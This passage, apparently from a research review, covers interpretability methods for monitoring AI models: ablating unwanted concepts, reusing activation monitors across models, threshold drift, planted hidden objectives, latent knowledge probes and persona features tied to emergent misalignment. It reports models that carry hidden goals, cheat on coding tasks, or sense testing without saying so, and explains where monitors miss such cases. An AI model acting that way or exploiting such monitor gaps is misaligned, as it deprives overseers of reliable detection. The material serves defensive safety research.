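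Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies human judgement during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Fine-tune a model on the task and subtract its earlier activations from its new ones.
2. Break these differences down into their main directions or into SAE latents.
3. Interpret these and select the ones that represent an unwanted concept.
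4. Fine-tune the original model on the task while removing those directions from its activations.

If the columns of $Q$ are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the last step replaces every activation $h$ at the chosen layers with

$$h - QQ^\top h .$$

For example, suppose the activation is $h = (2, 1)$ and the only unwanted direction is $q = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component of $h$ along $q$ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting $2q$ leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $q$. The later layers can't use that direction to reduce the training loss, so the model has to learn the task in another way. If the concept also lies along directions that nobody selected, the model can still learn to use it.

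The data used to select the directions also matters. Casademunt and colleagues look for unwanted concepts in a model trained on the task itself. To make the comparison fairer, *Inoculation Adapters* took the directions from the same data it used to train its own method, which came from outside the task. Success with that version wouldn't show that people can spot an unwanted concept from the task data alone, before they have seen how the model fails elsewhere.

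In both methods, the decision depends on an accurate description, and descriptions can be misleading, as they were for Kantamneni and colleagues' latents for living rooms and places in Italy.

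## What the evidence implies for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully check. For example, nobody may have time to review every line of a program an AI system writes overnight, and even an expert could miss a security hole. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trace the problem to unequal information between a very capable AI system and its evaluators. Some proposals give the evaluators AI assistants or have AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Another approach is to build a monitor, a classifier that reads a model's activations and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold.

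Such monitors matter more as models put less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Developers need labelled examples to build a monitor, and these are hardest to get for the work that most needs monitoring. They could build and test the monitor on a weaker model, whose work people can check, and then reuse it on a stronger one. If interpretable features transfer better than opaque ones, a monitor built from interpretable features should degrade less on the stronger model. People who know what a monitor responds to can also write test cases for it before they have any labels from the stronger model.

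### Four conditions for reusing a monitor

This plan works only if four conditions hold, and different kinds of evidence bear on each:

| Condition | Relevant evidence | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| The feature exists in the new model | Surveys of many models, retrained dictionaries | Readable features recur more often on average, but some don't recur and some opaque ones do |
| The map covers the situations that matter | Stitching, the coverage score | Maps work on text like the text used to fit them and can fail elsewhere, even for readable features |
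| The new model uses the feature | Steering, removing features | A direction that is good for reading a property may have little effect on behaviour |
| The monitor's threshold still holds | Error rates at a fixed threshold | Most studies report AUC, which ignores the threshold |

If each condition held for 90% of features, independently of the others, about 66% of features would meet all four conditions. Readability mainly affects whether the feature exists in the new model. The error bound for a mapped direction is the same whether or not anyone can describe the direction. A clear description also doesn't guarantee that the new model acts on the feature. For example, a feature for deception might respond to a novel about a swindler but stay inactive when the model itself misleads a user.

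### The same ranking with different errors

A monitor can keep its AUC in a new model and still become useless at its old threshold. Suppose its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless answers and 3 for harmful ones, and the developers set the alarm at 2. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, then

$$\text{missed} = \Phi(2 - 3) = 15.9\%, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 1 - \Phi(2) = 2.3\%, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.983 .$$

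Now suppose that the developers move the monitor to a new model that gives 100,000 answers, 100 of them harmful. The scores keep their order but shift or shrink:

| Scores | AUC | Harmful answers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the old model | 0.983 | 16 | 2,273 |
| All lower by 1 | 0.983 | 50 | 135 |
| All higher by 1 | 0.983 | 2 | 15,850 |
| All halved | 0.983 | 84 | 3 |

If a map fitted by ridge regression has poor coverage, it could realistically halve the monitor's scores. The monitor might then hardly ever raise an alarm, which would be easy to mistake for a sign that the model is well behaved.

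The developers could set a new threshold without any labels by flagging the same number of answers as before, 2,357 in 100,000. This would restore the original error rates in all three cases, but only because harmful answers are as common as they were in the old model. If the new model gave 5,000 harmful answers, flagging 2,357 would miss more than half. Setting the threshold on answers known to be harmless avoids this problem, but people can most easily verify answers to easy questions. Mallen and colleagues point out that a detector fitted on truthful answers to easy questions may also have to treat truthful answers to hard questions as normal, which makes the threshold difficult to choose.

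### Reusing a labelled dictionary

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, tried to reuse a whole dictionary of described features. They started with an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and mapped its latents into other models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 500,000 passages through both models and recorded the highest activation of each feature in each passage, giving a table $A_c$ for the dictionary and a table $A_s$ for the new model. The method that worked best chooses

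$$T = \arg\min_{T} \lVert A_s - A_c T^\top \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad TT^\top = I .$$

The constraint keeps the rows of $T$ at length 1 and at right angles to one another, so the map can't shrink some of them as ridge regression can.

Puri and colleagues tested whether the mapped direction picked out the passages on which the original latent was active, using 100 randomly chosen latents. The average AUC was between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on the model and layer. That is good enough for searching text but weak for an alarm. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, a monitor with an AUC of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 2.3% would miss about 72% of cases. The reported AUCs are averages over all 100 latents, so they don't show whether the well-described ones transferred better.

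Other results were stronger. Given passages about a concept, the map nearly always identified the right neuron in Llama, although the researchers tested this only on 454 neurons that had passed a reliability check. They also steered Llama towards ten concepts, at several layers at once. The mapped directions closed up to 85% of the gap between how often a concept normally appeared and 100%, compared with 2% for random directions. So at least for these concepts, the new model's behaviour depended on the mapped directions, which tests of reading alone do not establish.

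Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary on four language models together. To add a fifth, they fitted only a linear decoder $D$ that predicts the new model's activations $h$ from the latents' strengths $z$:

$$h \approx Dz .$$

The latents' strengths come from running the four original models on the same text. An active latent therefore shows that those models represented some property of the text, but an auditor needs further evidence that the new model represents it too. Wu and Che require such evidence, for example from changing the latent in the new model and observing the model's behaviour.

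The dictionary explained 41% of the variation in the activations of a new Mistral model and 27% for a new Qwen model, compared with 47% when Qwen was one of the four original models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the dictionary's version raised its next-token loss by 0.05 when Qwen was an original model and by 1.04 when it was new. A dictionary can therefore leave out about half of the variation and still keep most of what matters for next-token predictions, but the one that Wu and Che carried over to Qwen left out a lot that mattered.

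### The remainder problem

An overseer who reads only the interpretable features misses whatever the opaque ones do. Suppose a model inserts a security hole whenever the strengths of one interpretable feature and one opaque feature add up to more than 1. If the interpretable feature has a strength of 0.3 and the opaque one 0.8, the model inserts the hole, but an alarm set to trigger when the interpretable feature reaches 0.5 does not go off.

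The remainder includes the latents that have no clear description, which were most of those in Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary. It also includes whatever a dictionary fails to capture. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. A small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability, because it takes a great deal of computation to lower the loss of an already good model even slightly.

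Using a readable monitor to select models makes the harmful models it misses more important. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models are harmful, eight through readable features and two through opaque ones. Rejecting the eight lowers the share of harmful models from 10% to about 2%. But the monitor can't detect the other two, so passing it is no longer evidence that a remaining model is safe. Inspecting the training data may not help either, since traits can pass between models through lists of numbers that look meaningless.

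Wu and Che try to make the remainder visible by training a separate SAE on $r = h - Dz$, the part of the new model's activations that the shared dictionary doesn't explain. To test this, they gave Mistral and Qwen hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. In this SAE, the latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best relevant latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary trained on a pair of models. Suppressing the top six directions reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero.

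The test was easier than a real audit, because the researchers trained the SAE on conversations in which the model pursued the objective and ranked latents by how much they distinguished these from ordinary conversations. An auditor who doesn't know the objective can't make that comparison. The method also misses flaws that the four original models share, because the shared dictionary will include them as normal features. And the latents it finds have no descriptions at first, so auditors learn where to look but still have to work out what they have found.

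### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may represent the correct answer to a question even when its output is wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out in 2021, is the problem of getting a model to output what it represents as true. Researchers usually look for a pattern in the activations that indicates the true answer even when the output is wrong. The main difficulty is that people can label only the questions they can answer. On those questions, the true answer is usually also the answer people would believe, so a probe could learn to detect what people would believe instead of what is true, and then fail on questions that people get wrong.

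To test this, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, so that the models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made a systematic error when it contained "Bob". For addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. The researchers then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of each set with "Alice" in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with "Bob".

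On those hard questions, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUC of 0.53 for the truth. A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts reached 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give.

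Nobody described the properties that these probes combine, so generalising from easy to hard questions doesn't seem to require interpretable features. But each probe was used only in the model it came from, so the experiments don't test transfer between models. Training also required the models to keep giving Alice correct answers, which encouraged them to keep representing the truth. A model that was never rewarded for correct answers might not do so.

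Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't need to identify the correct answer. It learns the usual pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flags answers that deviate from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could catch some of the changes that interpretable features miss, because it can respond to changes nobody has labeled.

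An opaque monitor could be useful even if it is no more accurate than a readable one, provided that it makes different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 20% of cases would both miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but 20% if they missed the same cases.

### Persona features as an early warning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used readable features to detect emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about topics such as health and car repair. They then measured how fine-tuning changed the activity of 2.1 million SAE latents on 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. They steered with the 1,000 most promising latents and kept the ten that controlled the misalignment most strongly. One of these, the "toxic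 persona" latent, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

The latent also became substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas misalignment appeared in the tests only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This could be an early warning or a false alarm, depending on whether a model trained on 5% bad examples misbehaves in ways the tests missed. An early warning is more plausible because the latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

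Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehaviour and could grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was also brief enough for the original SAE to remain usable, so they needed no map between models. They found the toxic persona latent and three sarcastic ones among the 100 latents whose activity rose most, even when they used only the fine-tuning data and not the 44 questions. An auditor who read the descriptions of those 100 might have spotted the problem, but would still have needed to show that the latents caused it.

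Similar features occur in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that misalignment training amplified features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. Steering previously well-behaved models with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant directions exist before any misalignment training. But when Syed mapped misalignment directions between model families, random directions worked about as well. For now, finding the persona features separately in each model seems safer than mapping them from another model.

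### What researchers want from interpretability

Some researchers want readable explanations because auditors need to understand what they are examining. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The method trains new copies for each model, so it avoids the problems of mapping but loses the efficiency of reuse. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that the describing model can report reasoning that never took place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their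 case studies with independent methods, which addresses the objection for those cases but not for routine monitoring, where nobody can check every description.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, argue for readability because people need to be able to challenge an AI system's decisions, a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy. They also ask researchers to test interpretation methods on at least dozens of varied tasks before relying on them in new settings. Few methods for reusing features have been tested that broadly.

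Others are willing to use an opaque probe if it works on the model they need to monitor. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress empirically. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and designing new ones only if those fail. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this approach favours methods that do well on benchmarks over methods that produce understanding.

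DeepMind's approach is easier to defend when people can label enough of the target model's behaviour to test a probe on it. When they can't, as in much of scalable oversight, a probe that scores well on a substitute task may not work on the target. Interpretable features can help then, as they did when Marks and colleagues removed gender latents from a biography classifier.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Lindsey writes that it used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year it has given more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations and investigations into why models misbehaved. Some work on SAEs continues at Anthropic, whose *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant from its fellows programme in June.

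Some researchers are replacing SAE latents with ordinary neurons. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata judged that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B had one main function and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures, and found that SAEs mostly copied existing neurons. If this holds for other models, the uninterpretable remainder may be smaller than work on SAEs suggests, although a count of neurons doesn't show how much of a model's behaviour the unclear ones control.

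In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing a fine-tuned model with its original. Neurons have the advantage of not depending on a dictionary's random seed. But few of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied had a close match in a retrained model, so a monitor made of single neurons would probably need rebuilding for each independently trained model.
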